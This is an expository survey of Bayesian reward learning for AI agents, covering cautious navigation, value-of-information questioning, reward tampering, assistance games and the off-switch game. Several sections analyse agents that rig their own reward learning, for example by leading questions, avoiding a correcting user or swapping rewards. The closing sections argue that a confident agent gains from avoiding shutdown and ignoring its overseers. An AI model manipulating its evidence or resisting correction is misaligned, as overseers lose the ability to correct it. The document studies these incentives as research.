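A simulated navigation robot shows how easily the prior can produce behaviour that looks like caution. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained the robot on drives that stayed almost entirely on asphalt, in an area with grass but no mud, then tested it in three areas with mud. Each terrain could have a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1. The robot measured its uncertainty about each weight by the entropy of the weight's distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the entropy reached a threshold, the robot gave the terrain the lowest possible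 weight. Otherwise, it used the mean of the distribution.

With a uniform prior, the robot spent 21 per cent of its time in mud in the first area and none in the other two. With a prior that already ranked the terrains, its time in mud fell to 6 per cent in the first area and stayed at zero in the others. With a standard IRL method, it spent 31, 17 and 90 per cent of its time in mud in the three areas, because mud never appeared in the demonstrations and so its weight stayed at 0, above that of grass. Caution made the route much longer in the second area, about 430 units compared with 267, but did not consistently lengthen it in the others.

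But the rule for uncertain terrain was not responsible, because its entropy threshold was 0.99 and the entropy for mud was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the other. The robot therefore used the mean weight in both cases. With the uniform prior, the mean was −0.687 for mud and −0.258 for grass. The possible weights run from −2 to 1 and average −0.5, so a terrain with no evidence starts with a negative weight. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have set mud to −2, but with the uniform prior it would also have set grass to −2, and the robot would no longer have preferred one to the other.

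Caution also can't protect an agent from a possibility its prior rules out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method is unlikely to work unless the prior gives weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. For example, if the robot in Lavaland described terrain only by its colour values, there might be no linear reward function that separated lava from everything else, and then even the worst sampled reward function would be a poor guide.

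One response is to widen the distribution over rewards when there are signs that a model of the evidence is wrong. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) consider an agent that has learned conflicting reward functions from two sources. Multiplying the likelihoods is correct if both models of the evidence are right, but a conflict suggests that at least one is wrong, so they argue for retreating to a broader distribution. They assume that the agent then maximises expected reward. A cautious agent with this broader distribution would be better protected against a mistaken model, but would also find more states too risky to enter.

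The other response is to get more evidence. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, found that Inverse Reward Design on its own remained too uncertain to perform well in new environments, and that asking the designer well-chosen questions reduced the loss. In their example, Alice designs a program to book her flights but forgets to mention that she would pay 3 dollars more to avoid flying overnight. A cautious program could avoid all overnight flights, and Alice would then overpay whenever an overnight flight would have saved her more than 3 dollars. If the program asked her to choose between a cheap overnight flight and a more expensive daytime one, it could start to learn how much she minds flying overnight.

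## The case for learning more before settling on a target

Averaging and caution are both ways to choose a target using only the agent's current beliefs. If the agent can learn more about θ before it commits, it may do better than it would under either rule. In the three-state example, going to A earns 5.6 on average, while an agent that knew θ would earn 10.1 on average. The difference of 4.5 is the value of information, the expected gain in reward from learning something before acting. The agent should get a complete and reliable answer about θ if doing so reduces its reward by less than 4.5 points.

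### What a question is worth

Most questions remove only some of the agent's uncertainty about the reward function. To value a question, the agent works out its posterior and its best target after each possible answer, then averages the resulting rewards, weighting each by the probability of that answer. The table shows this calculation for three yes-or-no questions, assuming the person always answers correctly.

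| Question | Best target after "yes" | Best target after "no" | Average reward | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is θ₁ true? | A (10) | C (9) | 9.6 | 4.0 |
| Is θ₂ true? | C (12) | A (7.1) | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Is θ₃ true? | B (5) | A (7.3) | 7.1 | 1.5 |

The question about θ₃ is worth the least, although a cautious agent might ask it first because A is a disaster under θ₃. That hypothesis is unlikely, and ruling it out would not change the agent's plan to go to A.

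Unreliable answers are worth less. If the person answers the first question correctly 90 per cent of the time, the question's value falls from 4.0 to 3.0. Below about 56 per cent accuracy, the question is worth nothing, because the agent would go to A whatever the person said.

Apart from any penalty for asking, a question never has negative expected value for an agent that updates correctly. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues restate the standard proof in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026). The expected posterior equals the prior, so the expected reward of any fixed target, averaged over the possible answers, is the same as before the question. On average, then, an agent loses nothing by keeping its original target, and it gains if it switches when the answer favors another one. The proof assumes that asking changes only what the agent knows.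 If A might close while the agent waits for a reply, asking could do harm.

### What a visit can teach

An agent can also learn about θ by visiting a state, but only if it observes something there that depends on θ, such as the reward itself or a person's reaction. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that learn about the reward only by querying an expert. Such an agent learns nothing about a state's reward just by visiting it.

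If the agent does see its rewards, it can identify θ from a single visit to A, because A is worth 10, 2 or −10 depending on the hypothesis. A visit to C reveals only whether θ₂ is true, and a visit to B reveals nothing. If the agent can make two visits and collect both rewards, starting with A earns 15.7 on average (5.6 from the first visit and 10.1 from the second), compared with 12.2 for C and 10.6 for B.

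A worst-case agent that goes to B will have the same posterior afterwards, so it will go to B again and earn 5 points every time. This is another disadvantage of caution. But the first visit to A still has a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 points, and the calculation assumes that the agent survives to make a second visit.

### Exploring by sampling or with a bonus

Calculating the best plan over many visits soon becomes infeasible, so agents usually follow simpler rules. One is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (Ho, Singh and Guo, 2026) defines it as choosing each action with the posterior probability that it is the best one. In practice, the agent draws one θ from its posterior, acts as if that θ were true, updates on what it observes, and draws again.

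In the three-state example, where the probabilities are 0.6 for A, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for B, the first choice earns only 4.9 on average, less than going straight to A. The randomness helps only if the agent sees the results and can choose again. As evidence accumulates, the samples converge and the exploration stops by itself. Ho and colleagues cite proofs that the rule is close to optimal for repeated choices among a fixed set of options. The same rule can select which of a language model's outputs to show people for comparison.

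This approach is harder to apply when the agent has to travel to a goal. Ho and colleagues infer the values of actions from the equations that link values and rewards, because the reward at one step is not a noisy measurement of how good a long-term plan is. They also show that a convenient approximation to the likelihood can give substantial probability to plans that never reach the goal. An agent that sampled such a plan could wander indefinitely.

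The upper-confidence rule rewards uncertainty by scoring each state at its mean reward plus k standard deviations, reversing the sign of the cautious penalty. The scores are 5.6 + 6.3k for A, 5 for B and 3.6 + 5.5k for C, so A scores highest for every k ≥ 0. However, the rule is flawed because the standard deviation also counts unexpectedly low rewards. If A were worth −20 under θ₃ instead of −10, its score at k = 1 would rise from 11.9 to 13.5, even though A would be worse.

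The bonus substitutes for planning ahead. In *Gaussian Process Planning with Lipschitz Continuous Reward Functions*, Ling, Low and Jaillet (2015) consider a robot that measures an unknown quantity, such as wind speed, at each location it visits. They argue that if the robot plans several steps ahead and accounts for how its beliefs will change, it needs no separate bonus, because useful information already raises the later rewards in its plan. The two-visit calculation above works this way. But a measurement can take infinitely many values, so in general nobody can compute the best plan exactly. Their method instead finds a plan within a chosen margin of the best.

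### The ultrasound robot

Burke and colleagues built a robot that infers a reward and uses it to choose where to go. Its task was to find a tumour-like lump inside a soft container of ultrasound gel and take a clear picture of it. The lump was a blob of Blu Tack about 30 by 20 millimetres. A person demonstrated the task ten times by guiding the robot's arm by hand, using only the ultrasound monitor to see inside the container.

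Such demonstrations are hard to learn from because the person has to search. The usual method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. It therefore tends to give high rewards to whatever appears often, including the useless views the person passed through while searching.

Burke and colleagues assume instead that people usually improve their view as they go. They take pairs of images from the same demonstration and treat each pair as a comparison that the later image won. The probability of this result is

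p(later image wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_later − r_earlier)))

where r is the reward of an image. A later image that is one point better wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that is a point worse still wins 27 per cent of the time, so the reward can dip during the search. A neural network compresses each image to a short list of numbers. A Gaussian process, which is a distribution over functions that give similar outputs for similar inputs, then supplies a mean and a variance for the reward of any image.

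The first test of the inference used grid worlds with a hidden goal. The agent saw five demonstrations in each of 100 random grids, either from an expert that knew where the goal was or from one that had to explore. The table gives the average total reward the agent then earned.

| Method | Expert knew the goal | Expert had to explore |
|---|---|---|
| Burke and colleagues' ranking method | 9.51 | 7.42 |
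| Maximum-entropy IRL | 9.58 | 3.31 |
| Reward assumed to rise steadily over time | 7.39 | 2.77 |

The agent planned for the mean reward in all of these tests, so the gap between 7.42 and 3.31 is due to better inference and not to any use of uncertainty.

The scanning robot does use its uncertainty. It fits a second Gaussian process, which predicts the reward at each position of the probe from the positions it has already tried and the rewards that the first model gave to the images there. It scores every position in a region of 50 by 50 by 30 millimetres by the predicted mean plus a weighted standard deviation, moves in a straight line to the position with the highest score, takes a new image and repeats. (The printed formula subtracts the second term, but Burke and colleagues call it an upper confidence bound and describe it as a way of gaining information, so the minus sign is probably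 a slip.)

In 15 trials, the robot first explored the region and then settled above the lump, pressing firmly. Its final images had an average rating of 0.254, on a scale derived from 5,000 human comparisons. In another 15 trials with a maximum-entropy reward and the same search rule, the average was 0.119, and the robot missed the lump more often. The experiment compared two reward models, and every trial used the uncertainty term in the search, so the results don't show how much exploration contributed.

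The robot used each new image to learn where the good views were, but not what makes a view good, because the reward model it had learned from the demonstrations stayed fixed throughout. If that model had wrongly given high rewards to air pockets, more scanning would only have made the robot better at finding them.

### When the agent must travel to learn

The ultrasound probe can move directly to any position in its region, but in many other problems, one measurement restricts which others the agent can make next. *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* (Folch, Tsay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chemical reactor whose operator can slow the flow during a run but can't speed it up without risking inaccurate readings. Bayesian optimisation, the search for the maximum of an unknown function with few measurements, normally assumes that every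 point is available at every step. Folch and colleagues instead use an MDP to describe which points the agent can reach from its current one.

Their method keeps a set of states that could still be the best. A state stays in the set as long as its optimistic estimate is at least as high as the highest pessimistic estimate of any state. The agent then plans a route whose measurements will best separate the remaining candidates, which means making the largest value of

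Var( f(z) − f(z′) )

as small as possible, where f is the unknown function and z and z′ are any two candidates. The route doesn't have to pass through the candidates, because a measurement elsewhere helps if it is correlated with the difference between them. The variance depends on which states the agent visits but not on the order, so it is feasible to plan more than a hundred steps ahead. The agent replans after every step.

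In a simulated lake, a boat had to find the worst pollution, steer round obstacles and finish each trip at a port. The method identified the right place by the second trip in about half of the runs, while a simpler planner struggled for the first few trips. The method also did best on the reactor problem. On standard test functions with a limit on the size of each step, methods designed for that limit often did equally well.

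### Asking only what could change the plan

A question that reduces uncertainty about θ is useful only if its answer could change the agent's choice of target. Suppose the agent in the three-state example is also unsure whether a fourth state is worth −50 or −60, with equal probability. Asking would yield one bit of information, slightly more than the 0.97 bits from asking whether θ₁ is true. But neither answer would make the fourth state a sensible target, so asking would not improve the agent's choice.

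Lindner and colleagues illustrate the point with a robot that collects food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. There are four items, the robot has time for only four steps, and only two plans could be the best. Both plans include the cherry and leave out the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. If it tried to learn the whole reward function, it would ask about all four.

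Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning, starts by drawing reward functions from the posterior and finding a good policy for each, as in Thompson sampling. From these policies it selects the two whose difference in total reward is most uncertain. If w₁ and w₂ list how often each policy expects to visit each state, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the states' rewards, the variance of this difference is

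(w₁ − w₂)ᵀ Σ (w₁ − w₂)

States that both policies visit equally often cancel out of the difference between their returns. The agent then asks the question that it expects to reduce the variance of this difference the most. Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions by how much they would reveal about which policy is best, but rejected this because it would waste questions on distinguishing policies that are almost equally good.

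The experiments tested the method on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a computer standing in for the expert. The table shows the regret after 20 questions. Regret is how much less reward the learned policy earned than a policy trained on the true reward.

| How the agent chose its questions | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
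| To learn most about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| To separate the leading policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Choosing questions to learn the most about the reward function worked no better than choosing them at random. Lindner and colleagues' method produced much better policies, even though its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. However, it took about 40 hours, while the other methods took two or three. On a set of standard movement tasks with neural-network reward models, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questions on a few tasks.

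Which questions are useful also depends on the decisions still to be made. Lindner and colleagues assume a single environment and warn that their method may not be the best way to learn a reward function for use elsewhere. Active Inverse Reward Design, the method that Mindermann and colleagues use to ask about overnight flights, is meant for new environments. Alice already has a better flight than either of the two that the program asks her to compare, so her answer doesn't affect today's booking, but it will matter if those two are the only flights available on another day.

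Each question in this method is a small set of candidate reward functions, and the designer picks the one that would produce the best behaviour in the training environment. The program chooses the set with the highest expected information gain,

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | true reward) ]

where H is entropy. The first term favours questions with unpredictable answers. The second removes the part of the unpredictability that would remain even if the program knew the true reward, which comes from the designer's own mistakes.

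Asking a designer to choose from small sets of reward functions can reveal more than asking for the best one outright. If there are N candidates, a perfectly reliable designer who picks one from the full list can give only N different answers. If the designer instead compares them two at a time, the answers can reveal the complete ranking, which has N! possibilities.

In tests on flight booking and on navigation in a grid, as few as five questions with small random sets led to better choices in new environments than the original Inverse Reward Design, and well-chosen sets did considerably better still. The designer was again simulated, with exactly the error rate that the program assumed. One test also showed that low uncertainty is a poor goal in itself, because when the program wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear in the features, its uncertainty became very low and it still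 chose badly. None of these questions can reveal the value of something that never occurs in the training environment, such as the lava in Lavaland.

### When to ask and when to act

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues apply the value of information to language-model assistants. They treat the conversation as an assistance game, in which the person and the assistant share a reward that only the person knows at first. With their method, REVOIR, the assistant decides at each turn whether to ask a question or act on the request as it stands.

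Here θ is a plain-language description of what the user wants. REVOIR approximates the Bayesian update to the assistant's belief about θ after each message, because nobody can list every possible intention or reliably calculate how probable each one makes the message. In the question-answering tests, a language model proposes five hypotheses about what the user wants and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, divided by their sum, serve as the posterior.

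To value an action, REVOIR scores its result under each hypothesis and takes the weighted average. To value a question, it simulates how a user with each possible intention would answer, updates its belief, finds the action it would then take, and averages the rewards. It then subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading the question and writing the answer, and asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. Acting can also be informative in settings where the user can correct a bad answer, so REVOIR includes the expected benefit of a correction in the value of acting.

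One test used ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which an assistant prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 58.8 per cent of the preferences of users whose profiles it had as examples, and 56.0 per cent for new users. An assistant fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. Without examples, REVOIR satisfied 51.5 per cent for the first group of users and 49.5 per cent for the second, so the examples account for about half of its lead.

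REVOIR even scored about six points higher than an assistant that asked a question at every opportunity. Asking more questions can't explain this, so some of the improvement must come from how REVOIR forms its beliefs and plans. The ADAPT results therefore don't isolate the effect of its rule for asking. The tests on ambiguous factual questions are better evidence about that rule, because Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also ran a variant that had the same kind of belief but valued questions by how much they reduced uncertainty. With one small language model, REVOIR reached its best score of 0.55 after an average of 5.6 questions, while the variant asked up to 9 and stayed below 0.54. When users could correct wrong answers, REVOIR scored 0.57 with 3.6 questions and corrections per conversation. The variant scored slightly higher, at 0.58, but needed 6.9.

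Ordinary assistants built on reasoning models asked very few questions, and even fewer at higher reasoning effort, so general reasoning ability alone was not enough to make them learn more before settling on a target.

Language models played all the users in these tests. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases, but real people may tire of questions or answer them carelessly. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a pair of questions that are useful only together.

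### Steering one's own learning

An agent that learns its reward while pursuing it may be able to influence what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, use the example of a child who must become either a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to aim for. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child does best by asking the mother, even if asking her subtracts 1 point under either reward function, because 10 − 1 is more than 1.

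A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the reward function it expects to end up with, on average. In a small grid world, agents with riggable learning behaved strangely. One knew that the mother would say "banker" but walked over to ask her anyway, because the reward counted only after she had said it. Another knew that both parents would say "doctor", but it avoided them, stayed officially undecided and went for the banker's money. The agent valued this at 4.9, but it was worth −0.1 under the reward function that the parents would have given.

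Correct Bayesian updating about a fixed θ removes this incentive, as the discussion of Dewey's value learners noted. To see why, let a be the question or action that the agent chooses and e the evidence that results. The posterior the agent can expect, averaged over the evidence, is

Σₑ p(e | a) p(θ | e, a) = Σₑ p(e, θ | a) = p(θ | a) = p(θ)

The last step holds because nothing the agent does now can change what the person already wants. Suppose the agent asks the question about θ₁ and the answers are 90 per cent reliable. The person says "yes" with probability 0.58, which raises the probability of θ₁ to 0.93, and "no" with probability 0.42, which lowers it to 0.14. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is still 0.6. No question the agent could choose would make θ₁ more probable on average. A Bayesian agent also couldn't gain by avoiding the parents, because if it were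 sure of their answers, it would already have taken them into account.

The guarantee fails if the agent predicts the evidence with one model and interprets it with another. Suppose the agent in the three-state example knows a leading question that always makes the person say "θ₂", but its update rule treats the reply as 90 per cent reliable. Asking is then certain to raise the agent's probability for θ₂ from 0.3 to 0.79 and its estimate of C's value to 9.5. The agent would give up almost 4 points to ask this question, then go to C, which is worth only 3.6 on average. Under a correct likelihood, the reply would carry no information and the probability would stay at 0.3.

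An agent lacks this protection if a person's latest answer defines its reward instead of serving as evidence about it, as in the child's case, or if it maximises the output of a reward function that people keep updating. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that should collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks, which a visit to the user would correct. A standard reinforcement learner changes the settings so that both earn reward, and collects both. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function, and foresees that a correction would change its behaviour, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. A Bayesian learner that trusts the user visits as soon as possible to find out which is right. REVOIR is a less clear case, because a language model's scores need not average out to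 the earlier belief.

A constant average is not quite enough either. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, but the agent prefers to swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. To rule this out, the reward must depend only on facts about the world that the agent's actions do not affect. Armstrong and colleagues call a reward-learning process that meets this condition uninfluenceable.

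Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the agent pursue the reward it would have learned if it had followed some fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone writes in an envelope an hour from now can write the reward itself. It would gain nothing by doing so if it were told instead to maximise what the person would have written if nobody had switched the agent on. But designers have to define all of this precisely in advance, and the paper concludes that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

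Even a learner that can't steer its conclusions may collect evidence in harmful ways. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a Bayesian learner has an incentive to influence what the user tells it only to make the information more revealing. It could do this by forcefully interrogating the user. A penalty for asking questions prevents this only if it reflects how much the user minds being asked, which the learner may not yet know.

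## The case for leaving the decision to the person

An agent that asks a question still makes the final choice itself. It could instead announce its target and let the person stop it. A machine that is sure of its objective has an incentive to resist, because it can't achieve anything once someone has switched it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's summary of this problem, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Russell argues that a machine has good reason to accept correction if its only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences and it knows that it may be wrong about them.

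### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines the assistance game as an MDP with two players, a person and a robot. REVOIR applies this game to conversations. The starting state and the reward parameters θ are drawn from a probability distribution that both players know, but only the person observes θ. At each step, both players see the current state s and choose an action, and both receive the reward R(s, a, b; θ), where a is the person's action and b is the robot's.

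In the assistance game, the robot's objective never changes, and inference only makes it better at helping. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning learns to help that person get coffee. If it instead adopted the reward function it inferred, it would end up trying to get coffee for itself.

Games between players with different information are usually extremely hard to solve, because each player has to reason about everything the other may have seen. Here θ is the only secret, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with state (s, θ), in which a single planner can't see the full state and plans with a probability distribution over it. They prove that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's posterior over θ, so the robot doesn't need to remember anything else about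 the past.

The reduced problem is still large. At each step, the planner has to choose a rule that gives the person an action for every possible θ. With four actions and three hypotheses there are 4³ = 64 such rules, and with 20 hypotheses there are about a trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows θ. The method also works for a person who is not perfectly rational.

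### A person who knows the robot is learning

Ordinary IRL assumes that people act as they would alone. In an assistance game, the person knows that the robot is learning from their actions and can choose actions that teach it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with office supplies. The person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at first every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they earn 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more.

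When both players plan for this, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 to 0.55. Someone working alone would do so only if θ were exactly 0.5. The IRL model of the person is therefore wrong for anyone trying to be helpful.

The researchers also simulated a person who steered a robot around a grid to show it which areas were good. The usual expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A teacher also visited another good area. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost less reward after learning from the teacher. It learned best when it expected the person to be moderately reliable. If it expects random behaviour, it learns nothing, and if it expects perfect behaviour, many reward functions would explain the same path.

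Any argument for deferring depends on the person still being there. Once the person has gone and no more evidence will arrive, then by Ramachandran and Amir's theorem the robot should go back to maximising the mean reward.

### The off-switch game

The off-switch game is an assistance game with a single decision. The robot has a plan and three options: carry it out without asking, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off. Let U be the reward of the plan, measured so that being switched off is worth 0, and let π(U) be the probability that the person allows the plan. The robot's incentive to defer is

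Δ = E[ π(U) U ] − max( E[U], 0 )

The first term is the value of waiting, and the second is the value of the better alternative. If the person always decides correctly, π(U) is 1 when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0, so Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

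In the three-state example, the robot proposes A to a person who blocks it if its reward is negative. The person allows A under θ₁ and θ₂ and blocks it under θ₃, so the expected reward is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 6.6, compared with 5.6 for going to A without asking. Proposing B or C first doesn't change their expected rewards, because neither can have a negative reward. Letting the person decide therefore increases A's advantage over B from 0.6 to 1.6 and prevents the bad outcome that made a cautious agent avoid A.

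If the robot could go to B after a block instead of shutting down, the proposal would be worth 7.1, the same as asking whether θ₃ is true. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their result is the same as the theorem that free information never has negative value. Unlike an ordinary question, the proposal also gives the person control over what happens next.

The argument requires the person's decision to depend on U. If lightning disabled the robot with probability p, waiting through the storm would be worth only (1 − p) × 5.6, so the robot should avoid it. A robot that models the person as a random event like lightning will avoid the person too.

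### How reliable the person must be

Now suppose that the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. They allow a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Proposing A is then worth

(1 − e) × 6.6 − e × 1 = 6.6 − 7.6e

which exceeds 5.6 only while e is below 1/7.6, or about 13 per cent. More generally, let G be the average of max(U, 0) and L the average of max(−U, 0). For a plan with a positive mean, deferring pays if e is less than L / (G + L), the share of the total stakes that comes from possible harm.

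With a better fallback, deferring remains worthwhile even if the person makes more mistakes. If the robot goes to B after being blocked, deferring is worth 7.1 − 3.6e and is worthwhile until e reaches about 42 per cent. The person therefore needs to be more reliable if the off switch stops everything than if it returns the robot to a safe task.

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which the person allows a plan worth U with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)), where β again stands for reliability. At β = 0.5, the person wrongly blocks A 27 per cent of the time when it is worth 2, but less than 1 per cent of the time when it is worth 10. Proposing A is worth 6.4 at this level of reliability. At β = 0.1 it is worth only 4.4, and the robot should act without asking. The break-even point is at a β of about 0.21.

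If the robot's belief about U is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts. For any smooth function f of a Gaussian quantity, E[U f(U)] = μE[f(U)] + σ²E[f′(U)]. Replacing f with π and subtracting the value of the best alternative gives

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

where C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second part is what the robot would lose if those overrulings were random. The first part is the benefit of the person's knowledge, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision responds to U. With lightning, π′ is zero and only the loss remains.

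In an extreme case, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car is nearly certain of its task and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. If a robot is completely certain, deferring is optimal only if the person never makes a mistake, and even then the robot gains nothing by deferring. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

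Designers could try to make a robot more deferential by exaggerating its uncertainty, but it would have trouble choosing what to propose. If the robot in the three-state example ignored the noisy report and kept its flat prior, it would propose B, which is worth 5, instead of A, which is worth 6.6. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot performed best when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty reduced performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

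### Building houses without the plans

Early assistance games had about ten possible reward functions or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and only the person can see the plans. Each correct change to a block earns a point and each incorrect change loses one. The assistant can choose from more than 20,000 actions, although most are impossible at any given moment.

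The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It could build a house when given the plans, but it barely helped without them. Early in training, it lost points because most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing.

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts the person's next actions and the rewards, and a tree search uses these predictions to plan. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games by combining a network with search. The table shows results from 1,000 episodes with unfamiliar houses and a simulated person trained to imitate human players.

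| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the most adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Switching off the search after training made no difference to the results, so the trained network had already absorbed what the search contributed.

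Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the assistant with real players, who needed significantly fewer actions with it than without it. The players rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation, and nearly as helpful as an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

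This shows that a robot can plan with an enormous number of hypotheses about the reward and can treat a correction as evidence. It doesn't test the off-switch argument, because the assistant acts first and the player repairs any damage afterwards. A misplaced block lowers the score by one point and takes one action to remove. The case for asking first is strongest when mistakes are much harder to undo.

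### Settling the goal in one round

A robot built to help may still be impossible to steer if it misreads the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can happen in a small building task. ("Corrigible" means open to correction.) Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants either a short shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

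Suppose the robot gives the short shape a prior probability of 0.2 and assumes that people act as if they were alone. Someone who wants the short shape must put their block at the side. Someone who wants the tall one could put theirs in either place, and would choose the side half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for the short shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3

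and it puts its own block on top. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot puts its own at the side. Either way, they build the tall shape. Someone who wants the short one can't get it, however rational the robot believes them to be. This happens whenever the prior probability of the short shape is below 1/3.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution adds one round of reasoning about teaching. The robot imagines a person who expects it to draw the naive inference above and chooses their action accordingly. Each correct block is worth 1 point and each incorrect one −1, and the imagined naive robot makes some mistakes. With the paper's settings, someone who wants the tall shape can expect 1.76 points from starting on top and 1.32 from starting at the side. Someone who wants the short shape can expect −0.24 and 0.68, respectively. The real robot can therefore infer the tall shape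 from a block on top and the short shape from a block at the side. If the person is perfectly rational, it becomes certain of the goal after one action.

The paper proves that this one round is enough whenever every goal has its own signalling actions and the person loses no reward by sending the signal. The pair then gets as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start, so no other strategy can do better. The algorithm checks the condition, and its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

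The experiments calculate the robot's posterior in the same two-shape task for a range of priors and levels of rationality, without any human participants. The guarantee holds only in the limit of perfect rationality. If the prior is 0.2 and the person places a block at the side, the paper's formulas give the short shape a probability of 0.71 when the person's β is 5, but 0.31 when β is 1, which is still too low.

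The method can also do worse than the naive one if people don't teach. Suppose that 20 per cent of people want the short shape and that everyone acts as if they were alone. The naive robot builds the right shape for the 80 per cent who want the tall one. The robot that expects teaching builds the right shape for everyone who wants the short one but for only half of the others, which is 60 per cent of people in total. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the criticism that such robots are sensitive to their assumptions about people, but reply that the robot is at least more responsive to what the person does, so a person can steer it to either shape.

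### Fully updated deference

In both of these systems, the robot needs the person less once it has learned what they want. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, bases its main objection to Russell's approach on this. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an agent that expects to learn from people does better to observe them until it knows as much as it can about their preferences, and then pursue those preferences itself, than to let them switch it off. Once it has fully updated, it has no reason to defer, and if it can foresee this, it has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

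The same thing happens gradually in the off-switch calculation. Suppose the agent in the three-state example receives more independent reports with the same content as the first.

| Reports | Probabilities of θ₁, θ₂, θ₃ | Mean reward of A | Deferring pays if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 5.6 | 13% |
| 2 | 0.78, 0.20, 0.02 | 8.0 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.885, 0.111, 0.004 | 9.0 | 0.45% |

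After three reports, the agent should ignore anyone who makes more than about one mistake in 220 decisions. Even if the person is perfectly reliable, the agent has no reason to ask them about going to A more than once, because their first answer settles whether A's reward is negative.

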